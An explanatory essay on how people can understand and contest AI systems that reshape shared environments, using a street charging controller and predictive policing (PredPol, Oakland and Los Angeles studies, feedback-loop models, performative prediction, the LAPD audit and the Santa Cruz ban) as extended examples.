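# Understanding and Contesting AI Systems That Change Their Surroundings

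## What it means for an AI system to change its surroundings

Artificial intelligence systems differ in how much they change their surroundings. Some assess individual cases that people submit to them. A bank's credit model estimates the probability that a loan applicant will fail to repay, and the bank rejects the application if the estimate is above a threshold. Other systems act continuously on a setting that many people share. A charging controller, for example, is software that divides the electricity on a street's cable among the electric cars connected to it. Suppose forty drivers plug in one evening. Each car could draw 7 kilowatts, for a total of 280, but the cable can spare only 160, so the controller limits each car to 4. A driver who needs 28 kilowatt-hours then waits seven hours instead of four.

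The rejected applicant has a dated decision and can complain to the bank, but the people on the street have received nothing. The delay affects all forty drivers at once, as well as people who have no contract with the charging company, such as a patient whose visiting nurse arrives late. Researchers in human-computer interaction, philosophy and law study what such people can find out about a system, whether they have good reason to accept it, and how they can challenge it. Much of the researchers' vocabulary comes from cases like the loan and fits cases like the street less well.

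A system's environment consists of the people, places, markets and records that it senses or affects. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and can change it. Affected people are all those whose situation the system changes, whether or not they use it. An externality, such as the patient's wait, is a harm or benefit to people outside the exchange between an operator and its users.

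The loan and the street differ in degree. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (2026) that credit scoring can shut minority and low-income applicants out of credit and so perpetuate poverty. But that change builds up over years and many applications, while the controller changes the street every evening.

### Actions, objectives and adaptation

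An action is an output that changes the environment. Tajouri and colleagues distinguish a recommendation, which suggests what someone should do, from a decision, which allocates resources and thereby changes the state of whatever it acts on. A credit score on a loan officer's screen is a recommendation. The limit of 4 kilowatts is a decision because the software applies it to the cable without a person intervening, although few drivers would think of it as one.

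The objective is the quantity that engineers build a system to increase or decrease. The controller's objective might be the total energy delivered overnight, within the limit of the cable. The operator could instead give each car an equal share, or give priority to the emptiest batteries or to the drivers who pay most. Any of these rules can protect the cable, but each makes different people wait. So before the first car arrives, the operator has settled much of what the drivers might want to argue about.

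A system adapts when it changes its behaviour in response to what it senses. A simple controller divides 160 kilowatts by the number of cars present and never revises that rule, while a learning controller does revise it. Drivers adapt too. If charging is slow in the evenings, they may plug in at four o'clock, park in the next street or enter a false departure time to gain priority. The controller then records a new pattern of demand, and if it learns from those records, its earlier actions have shaped what it learns. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's actions change the data it next uses to learn or decide. Police software that learns from arrests it helped to bring about is a well-known example.

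Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and registering the results, has a standard notation for this. At each step *t* the system observes a state *s*ₜ and takes an action *a*ₜ. The environment then yields a reward *r*ₜ₊₁, a number that measures success, and a next state *s*ₜ₊₁. The system's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of

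*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. On the street, the state would include the load on the cable, the hour, and the charge in each battery. The action is the power limit. The reward might be the energy delivered in the next quarter of an hour, minus a large penalty for overloading the cable. The next state depends on the limit and on what the drivers do about it.

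Anything the reward function omits has no influence on training. If it counts only kilowatt-hours, delaying a charge carries no penalty, whether the driver sleeps until seven or is on call at midnight. The dependence of the next state on the action also distinguishes this setup from the credit model. Engineers usually train credit models on the records of past borrowers, as though the models' outputs did not affect later applicants. Many controllers in use follow fixed rules without learning, but the notation still helps identify which part of the system a complaint is about. A driver may object to what the controller senses, the limit it sets, the operator's measure of success, or the conditions that one evening's charging leaves for the next.

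### What people can know about a system

Designers faced a version of this problem well before the current generation of AI. *Intelligibility and Accountability* (Bellotti and Edwards, 2001) examined context-aware systems, which sense where people are and what they are doing and then act on it, for example by redirecting a person's phone calls to the office they have just entered. The paper required such systems to show their users "what they know, how they know it", and what they do as a result, and it defined this as intelligibility.

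Bellotti and Edwards use a thermostat as an example. A homeowner who feels hot and reads a moderate setting on the dial can infer that the air conditioner is faulty. If the dial were hidden or blank, the air conditioner might work just as well, but the homeowner couldn't tell a fault from a bad setting. Bellotti and Edwards also wanted designers to show what an action will do before the user takes it, confirm it afterwards, disclose who else is acting through the system, and leave control with the user, especially where interests conflict. The form of control should depend on how certain the system's inference is. If there is slight doubt about what the user wants, an easy way to correct the result is enough. If the doubt is significant, the system should ask for confirmation before acting. If there is no real basis for an inference, the user should choose from the available options.

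These principles suit a person who can adjust the system. On the street, the operator controls the setting, and forty people with different timetables live with it. A related difficulty is that a system can affect people before they become users. Bellotti and Edwards came across this themselves when one of them took part in an evaluation of PEPYS, a system that logged activity in a research laboratory, and was surprised to learn that it had tracked her movements before she volunteered to use it.

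Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, argued that intelligibility matters only as far as it helps particular people reach their goals, so different people need different kinds. Engineers, who build and modify a system, need causal-process intelligibility, which covers the architecture, parameters, training data and internal workings. Users, who apply the system to a task, need function-based intelligibility, which means knowing what it is for and under which conditions it performs acceptably. "Affectees" do not interact with the system directly, but its performance affects their goals. They need difference-making intelligibility, which means knowing how the output would have changed if the inputs had been different. For example, someone identified by a face-recognition system would want to know which features of the face, the lighting or the camera made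 the difference.

Operators often cite trade secrets when they refuse to give information. The scheme is useful here because only causal-process intelligibility requires proprietary details. Its weakness is that it assigns Affectees a modest aim. Zhou and Danks reason that these people control at most the inputs and cannot change the wider arrangement without substantial effort, but someone who challenges a system has decided to make that effort. A resident who wants the charging company to adopt a different objective needs to know the present one, and so needs the function-based knowledge reserved for Users. The scheme can accommodate this, because it sorts people by their goals and lets them move between groups, but a company that reads it as a list of what to tell the public would tell the public too little.

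In October 2026, *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang) shifted attention from the person to the question. It defines a system as transparent to someone to the degree that its structure can answer that person's legitimate questions, meaning those that arise from the rights, obligations and practical responsibilities of the person's role. For example, a job candidate may ask why the employer turned her down, and an auditor may ask whether all candidates were treated equally. To find out whether an answer exists, the paper models the whole decision process, including its human parts, as a network of places that hold information and channels that transform it. It applies this method to an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to adopt.

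A driver might ask why their car charged slowly at a street charger on Tuesday. One company may hold the record of the load on the cable, and another the record of the limit that the software set. If neither kept Tuesday's figures, no truthful answer exists. Brännström and colleagues deliberately set aside whether the recipient would understand the answer, because the answer must exist first. It is therefore useful to distinguish transparency from intelligibility. Transparency is the availability of information about a system, its purpose and its effects. Intelligibility is how far a given person can understand what the system does, why and with what effect, well enough to act on it.

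The two papers differ on whether an explanation must be true. Zhou and Danks accept that a false statement can make a system more intelligible, typically a simplification whose errors never matter for the person's goal. Brännström and colleagues require the answer to be true of the underlying process. A simplification is enough for a driver who only wants a full battery by morning. But if the driver disputes the controller's rule, the dispute may be about the omitted detail, so the stricter requirement is right in that case. That requirement still has a gap, because somebody must recognise a role before its questions count as legitimate, and the patient waiting for the nurse may not be on anyone's list of roles.

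### Explanation and justification

An explanation is an account of how a system came to behave as it did. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with an income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults, using SHAP, a method that splits a model's output into a contribution from each input. The model starts from a base score of 0.4. The low income adds 0.2, the defaults add 0.3 and the stable job subtracts 0.1, which gives a risk score of 0.8, above the bank's threshold. The applicant can follow this sum and still ask who set the threshold and why it is right to reject people who score above it.

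Those questions ask for a justification. The distinction between justification and explanation owes much to Henin and Le Métayer. Tajouri and colleagues report that the two researchers treat an explanation as a transfer of knowledge from the system to the person. It is descriptive, and intrinsic in that it concerns only the system itself. A justification is normative and extrinsic, since it gives a reason why the outcome is right by a standard outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm. In an illustrative dialogue, a bank rejects an applicant whose debts exceed 45 per cent of income. It cites its credit policy, which is based on consumer-credit regulation meant to prevent over-indebtedness. When the applicant mentions a new permanent job, the bank replies that it must hold everyone to the same standard.

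A challenge usually needs both an explanation and a justification. Without the explanation, the applicant does not know whether to dispute the debt ratio, the repayment history or something else. Without the justification, an applicant who knows the ratio was 47 per cent still cannot argue that the bank misread its own rule, that the rule allows exceptions or that the bank had no authority to make it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) links this to record-keeping, because nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded. *Let Me Take Over* adds that showing a decision to be both correct and permissible means looking beyond the algorithm to the fairness of the outcome and the actions of other people and systems.

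Tajouri and colleagues disagree with Henin and Le Métayer about what makes a justification succeed. They argue that a justification does not always need an external norm, but must seek the agreement of the person who receives it. Their evidence comes from Parcoursup, the French platform for university admissions, which leads to roughly 23,000 appeals a year to the regional authorities. Its designers defend it as lawful, and most rejected applicants do not dispute this. But the legal defence does not address their belief that a good student deserves a place on the course of his or her choice.

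However, agreement is an unreliable test because people can agree with a bad reason. Tajouri and colleagues themselves describe a firm that filters out job applicants from outside an affluent district and says it wants to support the local economy. This reason sounds public-spirited but may hide discrimination. Acceptability is therefore better understood as whether affected people have good reason to accept a system, rather than whether they tolerate it or someone has persuaded them to accept it.

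### Contesting without understanding

People who dislike a system can contest, resist or appropriate it. Contestation means demanding that those responsible justify, change or stop a decision, a system or its use. Resistance means evading or subverting a system without making such a demand, as the driver does by entering a false departure time. Appropriation means using a system for one's own purposes, in ways its designers may not have intended, as when neighbours use the charging app's load display to agree who plugs in on which night.

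A system is contestable when it and the institution around it are open and responsive to contestation. Alfrink et al. apply this to a system's whole lifecycle, from design onwards, so that people can intervene before a harmful decision is made. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) draws on earlier work to name two conditions for contestability: access to the necessary information and an adequate channel for requesting an intervention. An operator that publishes a great deal of information may still have no one to answer complaints.

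Walmsley (2020) argued in *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency* that people can have the means to challenge an AI system's output even if they cannot understand how the system produced it. Outward transparency, which concerns the relations between a system, its developers, its users and the media, may be easy to achieve, but functional transparency, which concerns the system's inner workings, is often much harder. Where functional transparency is out of reach, Walmsley argued, contestability may be an acceptable alternative.

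One way to test this is to ask what would show that a decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) offers definitions that help answer that question. Suppose a school's software flags students for cheating. The school would like to act on *y*, which is 1 if the student cheated and 0 if not. Since it cannot observe *y*, it relies on features *x*, such as the submitted answers, and acts when the probability of cheating given those features, *p*(*x*), exceeds a threshold τ. In practice, the school doesn't know the true probability and may not have the true features, so it uses a model's estimate *p̂* and the recorded features *x̃*. A decision can therefore be wrong because the model's estimate is poor, because the recorded features are false, or because even accurate features are misleading about whether the student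 cheated.

Three kinds of evidence follow, and they differ in how far Walmsley's claim holds for them:

- **Overruling evidence** is a fact that the model did not consider. A student who can prove that the work is her own needs to know nothing about the software.
- **Incorrect feature values** require the person to see the record, but not to understand the model that processed it.
- **Predictive multiplicity** means that other models, with equally good support from the data and from theory, give conflicting predictions for the same person. Only someone who can train or obtain those models can show this, which in practice means the operator or an expert with access.

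So Walmsley is right about a large class of challenges. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) disagrees, arguing that contestability requires an explanation, but it also warns that the technical explanations now available would limit the grounds for a challenge. The two views are closer if "explanation" includes the record and the rule as well as the system's inner workings. Muralidharan and Savulescu go further than Walmsley, arguing that understanding why a decision is correct serves contestability better than seeing inside the algorithm.

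Discrimination is the hard case for all of them. An employer may be able to give a good reason for rejecting a candidate even though its software rejected her because of her race. *Justifiability and AI* distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of a decision, from motivating reasons, which actually produced it, and holds that after-the-fact explanations ordinarily fail to provide motivating reasons. If so, asking only for normative reasons is realistic, but it won't tell the candidate why she was rejected. To find that out, she needs some evidence about how the software behaves.

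### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations are meant to provide that evidence without examining the model's internals. They describe how an output would change if certain inputs were different, for example, "with 2,000 more in income you would have been accepted". To produce one, a program searches for the smallest change to the application that would make the model approve it. Formally, it looks for the *x*′ that minimises the distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) from the original input *x*, among all inputs with the favourable outcome. The program only needs to run the model repeatedly, and a layperson can understand the result.

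Suppose the bank has recorded an income of 28,000, and the model would approve the same application at 30,000. An explanation that tells the applicant this gives her a target. This kind of help is called recourse, and it assumes the rejection was sound. If she in fact earns 31,000, she can also see from the explanation that the bank's record is wrong. But if her income is correct and the bank has overstated her debts, the same explanation leads her to look for a better-paid job and leaves the error in place.

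Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, examine how often the lucky version occurs. They define contestability narrowly, as providing information that a person can use to support a demand that a decision be revoked. Unlike recourse, which concerns a future decision and assumes cooperation, contestability concerns a past decision and is adversarial, because the operator may prefer that nobody find the mistake. On their account, the information need only show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

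Even by that standard, their verdict is largely pessimistic. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision. A rejected candidate might have been interviewed with one more internship, with a higher score on a personality test, or if he had been white. Knowing about the internship helps him seek recourse, while knowing about race gives him grounds for complaint. An operator that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can mention the internship and leave out race. Testing each suspect characteristic alone is also not enough, since a model may turn down a candidate who would have succeeded as a white man, but not if only race or only sex had been changed. The number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, so ten characteristics with one alternative value each give 1,023.

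Background knowledge is another obstacle. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan, for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. The pattern is plausible, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a condition in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. He has to know all of this to use the explanation to contest the prediction. Huang and Grote also note that where the likely fault is a clerical error, the bank would do better to show applicants their records and ask whether they are correct.

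Freiesleben and colleagues are stricter still. Suppose an applicant learns that the model would have approved her if she had asked for a larger loan. This odd result suggests that the model is wrong somewhere near her case, but the error may be in approving the larger loan rather than in rejecting hers. The two papers differ mostly in purpose. Huang and Grote ask only for a second look at the file, which evidence of a nearby error may justify, while Freiesleben and colleagues want grounds for reversing the decision.

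As a remedy, Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and the system. They limit the number of queries because repeated queries can expose private data or allow someone to reconstruct the model. The proposal would stop an operator from selecting only harmless explanations, but it would cost money. The argument for it relies on worked examples and includes no trial of how often applicants would find what they need.

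### Beyond the single decision

All of this assumes a person who has received a decision. On the street there may be no single decision to appeal. The controller resets its limit many times a night, and each setting may follow correctly from the load on the cable and will have expired by morning. Counterfactuals about one driver's conduct are little more help. If that driver had stayed away, the other thirty-nine cars would have received 4.1 kilowatts each instead of 4. Only a thicker cable or a different rule for sharing would have mattered, and a driver who wants either must contest the objective, or the operator's choice to use the system at all.

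The people harmed may also not be users. The patient has no account with the charging company, no recorded features to correct and no inputs to vary. Procedures for contesting AI decisions commonly begin when the operator notifies someone of a decision and the ability to contest it, as in a model that *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* describes. The patient will get no such notice and may never connect the nurse's lateness with a charging cable.

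Some effects are visible only in aggregate. A driver whose car charges slowly one night cannot tell whether the cause is the cable, the car or chance. If cars in one district regularly charge more slowly than cars in another, the difference will show only in records from many streets over many months, which the operator holds. Huang and Grote observe that a model can unjustly harm a group without harming every individual in it. Each driver in the slower district might therefore complain and fail to prove that their own car received less than it should have, even if the district as a whole did.

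## Predictive policing: software that changes the records it learns from

Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will occur (place-based systems) or who will commit them (person-based systems). Police use the forecasts to decide where to patrol or whom to watch. Both kinds of system learn from police records. Since police work produces many of those records, a forecast that changes what officers do can also change the data behind later forecasts, creating a feedback loop.

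### From records to patrols and back

The California company PredPol sold one of the most widely used place-based systems. Its program borrows a model from the study of earthquakes. A burglary raises the chance of another one nearby, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, and the extra risk then fades. The program divides a city into squares and estimates the rate of crime in each square at time *t* as

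*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *kω* exp(−*ω*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here *μ* is the square's background rate, the *t*ᵢ are the times of earlier incidents there, *k* is the number of further incidents each one tends to set off, and *ω* is how fast that effect fades. The formula doesn't use race or information about individuals, as the company often pointed out. It also doesn't account for crimes that nobody recorded, or for where officers were when they recorded the others.

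The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) first used PredPol in 2011, in its Foothill area. According to the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General (2019), the software analysed ten years of crime data and drew small red boxes on a map for each twelve-hour period. Officers drove to the marked areas when they had no radio calls to answer. The LAPD used the forecasts for vehicle theft and theft from vehicles.

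*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes incidents that residents report, for instance by telephone, from incidents that officers discover on patrol. Both kinds enter the system's records. Officers can discover incidents only where they go, so software that directs patrols partly determines its own future data. Residents' reports do not depend on patrols in this way, although they do depend on whether residents trust the police enough to call.

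### Oakland's drug records

No city has a complete list of its crimes to check police records against. As a substitute for such a list of drug offences, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) estimates the number of drug users in each grid square of Oakland, California. It combines a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-white and low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

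Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. It mostly flagged places already over-represented in the records. If police had followed its predictions, they would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

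This first result comes from an uneven starting record, without any feedback. For the second, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime in a square once the software had sent them there, and added the extra incidents to the data for the following days. The gap between the forecasts for flagged squares and those for the rest of the city then kept growing.

One objection is that the estimates place drug users at home, while drug crime may happen elsewhere. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) defends the study in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. It replies that about 65 per cent of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near a person's home. It adds that the second result doesn't depend on the estimates, because even a representative police record would become unrepresentative as officers found more crime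 wherever the software sent them.

That reply is correct about the mechanism, but the 20 per cent is an assumption, and the simulation cannot show how much extra crime real officers record. Lum and Isaac also had no forecasts that PredPol had issued to a police force. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, explained that independent studies were rare because the companies had not released their raw data.

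### Two neighbourhoods and an urn

Ensign and colleagues asked whether a system of this kind could ever learn the true crime rates. They reduced the problem to one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B, and represented the records as an urn of balls, red for incidents in A and black for incidents in B. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random. A red ball sends the officer to A and a black one to B.
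2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of the crime and A's share of the patrols. The model assumes that the officer always discovers crime at its true rate, which is a generous assumption about the police.

Suppose first that the neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a value that depends on chance and the starting balls. This value is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one of each, every final split is equally likely, so A may receive 90 per cent of the patrols even though it has only half of the crime. An officer who chose a neighbourhood by tossing a fair coin each day would soon discover that the rates are equal.

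If the rates differ, the outcome is worse, because the district with the higher rate is certain to end up with all of the patrols. Suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime 10 per cent of the time and a visit to B 11 per cent. B gains balls slightly faster per visit, and the extra balls bring extra visits, until no patrols go to A. Ensign and colleagues repeated the exercise with Lum and Isaac's figures for the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents. Based on the estimated crime rates, the busier district should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them.

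Reports from residents weaken the effect but do not remove it. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, if reported and discovered incidents count equally and reports track the true rates, the paper's formula gives B about 53.6 per cent of the patrols, compared with a correct share of 52.4 per cent. The alarming result therefore depends heavily on the record consisting of incidents that police discover themselves, which is closer to true for drug possession than for stolen cars.

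Relying on victims' reports introduces a different distortion. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and co-authors that used only crimes reported by victims. Districts where victims seldom went to the police received fewer predicted hotspots than their crime warranted. A resident there might complain of too little policing but would have just as little chance of tracing it to the software.

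### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the forecasting program's input without changing the program itself. The more often officers patrol a neighbourhood, the larger the share of their discoveries there that the police should discard before retraining. In the urn model, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding a new ball only if the two drawn balls differ in colour.

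Suppose that A receives 90 visits and B receives 10, and that one visit in ten uncovers a crime in either place. The officer records nine incidents in A and one in B. The filter discards each record from A with a probability of 90 per cent and each record from B with a probability of 10 per cent, leaving an average of 0.9 from each. The filtered records now correctly show that the neighbourhoods are alike. A police force that wanted to keep all its data could instead weight each incident in inverse proportion to the patrol rate where it occurred.

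Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on PredPol's algorithm in 300 one-year simulations. Without the filter, the share of patrols varied widely between runs and did not converge on the correct figure. With the filter, the share still fluctuated considerably, but around the correct figure.

To use the filter, the force must know how often it patrolled each place and which incidents its officers discovered rather than residents reported, because only discoveries need filtering. The proof also assumes that discoveries and reports both follow the true crime rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the filter may fail where they do not. If officers search people more readily in A than in B, that difference stays in the data, because the filter corrects only for the number of patrols. Residents might also dispute the aim of patrolling in proportion to crime.

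### The general theory

Police forecasts are among the many predictions that affect what they predict. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, as well as Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell their argument in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. If the forecast and the outcome it causes both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, then a graph of one against the other must somewhere meet the diagonal on which the two are equal.

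Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, carried the idea into machine learning. Engineers ordinarily assume that data come from a fixed distribution *D*, and they look for the model parameters *θ* with the lowest average loss, a measure of error. Perdomo and colleagues replace *D* with *D*(*θ*), the distribution that arises once somebody deploys the model *θ* and acts on it. The average loss on that distribution is the performative risk:

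PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

The difficulty is that *θ* appears twice, so a new model changes both the predictions and the data against which engineers judge them. Since engineers seldom know how *D*(*θ*) changes with *θ*, they usually retrain: they deploy a model, collect the data that follow, fit the next model to those data and repeat. A model is performatively stable if retraining produces the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

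The stable forecast and the optimal forecast can differ. For example, a coin's chance of heads might be 0.7 plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half. The stable forecast is about 0.722, which equals the resulting chance of heads. However, if the loss is squared error, the optimal forecast is 0.75. The chance of heads is then 0.725, so the forecast is slightly too high. The higher forecast also makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the expected loss by more than the overstatement adds.

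Whether retraining settles down depends on three quantities. The first, *ε*, is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the most that the distribution can shift for each unit of change in the model. The second, *γ*, measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and the third, *β*, how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

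*ε* < *γ*/*β*

and that each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained forecast jumps between 0 and 1 for ever. Later researchers have looked for gentler procedures. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this work, lists several, including one that slows retraining to prevent large jumps between one model and the next.

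### A forecast that doubles the record

In a hypothetical district, the police record 10 incidents a month when they send no extra patrols. They then start sending extra patrols in proportion to a forecast, and each predicted incident leads officers to record an additional half an incident. The monthly record is now 10 plus half the forecast. Each month, the software uses the latest record as its new forecast.

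| Month | Forecast | Recorded incidents | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| Long run | 20 | 20 | 0 |

With squared error as the loss, *β* and *γ* are both 2, so the condition for convergence is *ε* < 1. Here *ε* is one half, so the error halves every month. If each predicted incident added 1.2 recorded ones, the forecasts would run 10, 22, 36.4 and keep rising until the police had no more officers to send. Patrols may also deter crime. If each predicted incident prevented half a recorded one, the forecasts would run 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and so on, approaching 6.67. The final forecast would be accurate, but it would understate the crime the district would have without patrols.

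In the table, an auditor who arrives after a year finds that the forecast and the record are both 20. The software passes the test because it has doubled the record. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data that a stable model generates never contradict it. They divide a model's success into learning (fitting present conditions) and steering (moving conditions towards the prediction). The forecast of 20 does badly at learning, with a squared error of 100 against the original record of 10. Steering removes all of that error by raising the record to 20.

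Explaining the forecast does not help either. A resident who asks why the software predicts 20 incidents can be told, truthfully and completely, that the police recorded 20 last month. A counterfactual explanation would add that a record of 19 would have produced a forecast of 19. Neither explanation includes the 10 incidents that the police would have recorded without the extra patrols. To find that number, the police would have to withhold the extra patrols from some districts or on some days, preferably at random, and compare the records. Residents can demand such an experiment but cannot run it themselves.

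### What the field trials found

Los Angeles did run an experiment, but on a different question. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports on a randomised trial in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with twenty boxes, 500 feet on each side. The algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a police analyst chose them on others, and the officers did not know which had chosen them. The trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

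At average levels of patrol, crime fell by 7.4 per cent on the algorithm's days and by 3.5 per cent on the analysts' days. Only the 7.4 per cent fall was statistically significant, and the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better than the analysts.

The shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the boxes the algorithm chose as in the other boxes. But the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Their arrests per crime were about the same as in the other boxes in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5 per cent against 14.9 per cent.

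This is the best evidence in the software's favour, but Brantingham and Mohler had an interest in the result, having also co-written the paper that published PredPol's algorithm. They acknowledge that arrests are an imperfect guide to stops and searches, and that the trial could not show whether arrests were biased on both kinds of day. They also note that most place-based systems rely on crimes that the public reports, unlike the drug data that Lum and Isaac used, and they expect worse results if a force feeds in arrests or crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

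A more important limit here is that the trial could not detect a bias that built up slowly in the records. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same division, so incidents recorded on one kind of day could inform the maps for the other. Such a bias would have affected both and cancelled out of the comparison. Semsar and colleagues also note that the study did not examine where patrols concentrate after long use.

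PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, offered a different defence in the Los Angeles Times article *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020). He said that without software, officers have to rely on their own judgement, which is open to error and bias. Semsar and colleagues tested a similar claim by simulating 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They compared predictive systems with hot-spot policing, in which a department uses simple statistics to send officers where crime has been high. Hot-spot policing also produced feedback. The predictive systems were fairer and more accurate over the period, but their bias grew faster, so a longer simulation might have reversed the ranking. In some versions, the feedback loop sent a growing share of officers to white neighbourhoods, contrary to the result for Oakland.

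MacDonald is therefore right that removing the software does not remove the loop. The Baltimore study also weakens any general claim about whom the loop harms, because that depends on the city and the records. Campaigners elsewhere cannot rely on the Oakland findings alone and would need a study of their own police force.

### Los Angeles: an audit without an answer

In Los Angeles, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local group that campaigns against police surveillance, opposed PredPol and Operation LASER. Operation LASER combined hotspots with lists of "chronic offenders". The coalition argued that both programmes relied on data from racial profiling, Courthouse News reported. In May 2018 the coalition published a report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, and it asked the inspector general to investigate, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*.

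The campaigners wanted the programmes abolished. MoveOn's petition *LAPD Must Rescind Predictive Policing programs PredPol and Operation LASER Immediately!* demanded their "immediate dismantlement" and an audit. Courthouse News noted that the coalition also asked where the hotspots were, how many times police had shot people in them, who was on the lists, and how a listed person could contest being listed.

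Being on one of LASER's lists could also raise a person's score. Analysts gave people points for gang membership, for being on parole or probation, and for violent or gun crimes, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years. The department told the inspector general that this meant an interview involving a gun. Each area put its twelve highest scorers on bulletins that officers could use to seek people out, and a new contact could add another point. CBS News, citing the audit, reported that almost half of those listed had at most one arrest for a violent crime.

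The inspector general's audit, published in March 2019, found that areas chose chronic offenders inconsistently and that the database could not be used to assess what the programme had achieved. The auditors could not judge PredPol's effect on crime, and gave up the more detailed comparison between patrols and crime, because the two computer systems that logged officers' hours in the boxes disagreed. For the Devonshire area, one system showed 3,877 hours in a year and the other 901, while for Harbor the figures were 9 and 373.

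Ensign and colleagues' correction requires these figures, because a department cannot adjust for the time its officers spent in a place unless it knows how long they were there. The same audit also offers some evidence against a strong feedback loop. Much of the time in the boxes came from officers driving through or from vehicles not in service, and officers seldom began stops or other activity there. If they did little in the boxes, they can have added few newly discovered crimes to the records, and there is little reason to think they prevented much crime.

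In April 2019 the police chief, Michel Moore, ended the chronic offender programme, which the department had been planning to revise so that people could learn that they were on a list and appeal. Audacy's *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program* reported Moore as saying that the department would not keep programmes that failed to produce results. The department kept PredPol, and Moore told the commission that data-driven strategies improve both policing and public safety. In October 2019 the department promised a unit to oversee its data programmes, consultation with community groups before it introduced new ones, and regular reports on the people and places it targeted.

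A week after the police commission voted on 15 October, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2019) demanded that the commission annul the vote, which the coalition believed legitimised PredPol. In a later letter, the coalition cited the objections of hundreds of academics and the inspector general's difficulty in auditing the system. The department stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and Moore attributed the decision to budget pressure from the pandemic. The campaign obtained the audit and the end of the lists, but officials never answered the argument about feedback.

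### Santa Cruz: a ban with a condition

Santa Cruz, where PredPol had its headquarters, began a pilot in 2011. A new police chief, Andy Mills, suspended it in 2017. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, the city council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing, making Santa Cruz the first American city to ban it. Nearly 400 residents had signed a petition by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and the local branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, backed the measure.

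The campaigners relied on the general argument and on research from elsewhere. ACLU of Northern California's *Banning Dangerous Surveillance Tech is One Step Towards Wider Police Reform* warned that the software replicated discriminatory patterns by relying on biased data. Mills agreed with the ban for a more practical reason. He told the Los Angeles Times that the forecasts might have worked if officers had used them to solve problems together with residents, but the department had used them "to do purely enforcement", which led to conflict. He thought the police should have asked residents about their concerns beforehand.

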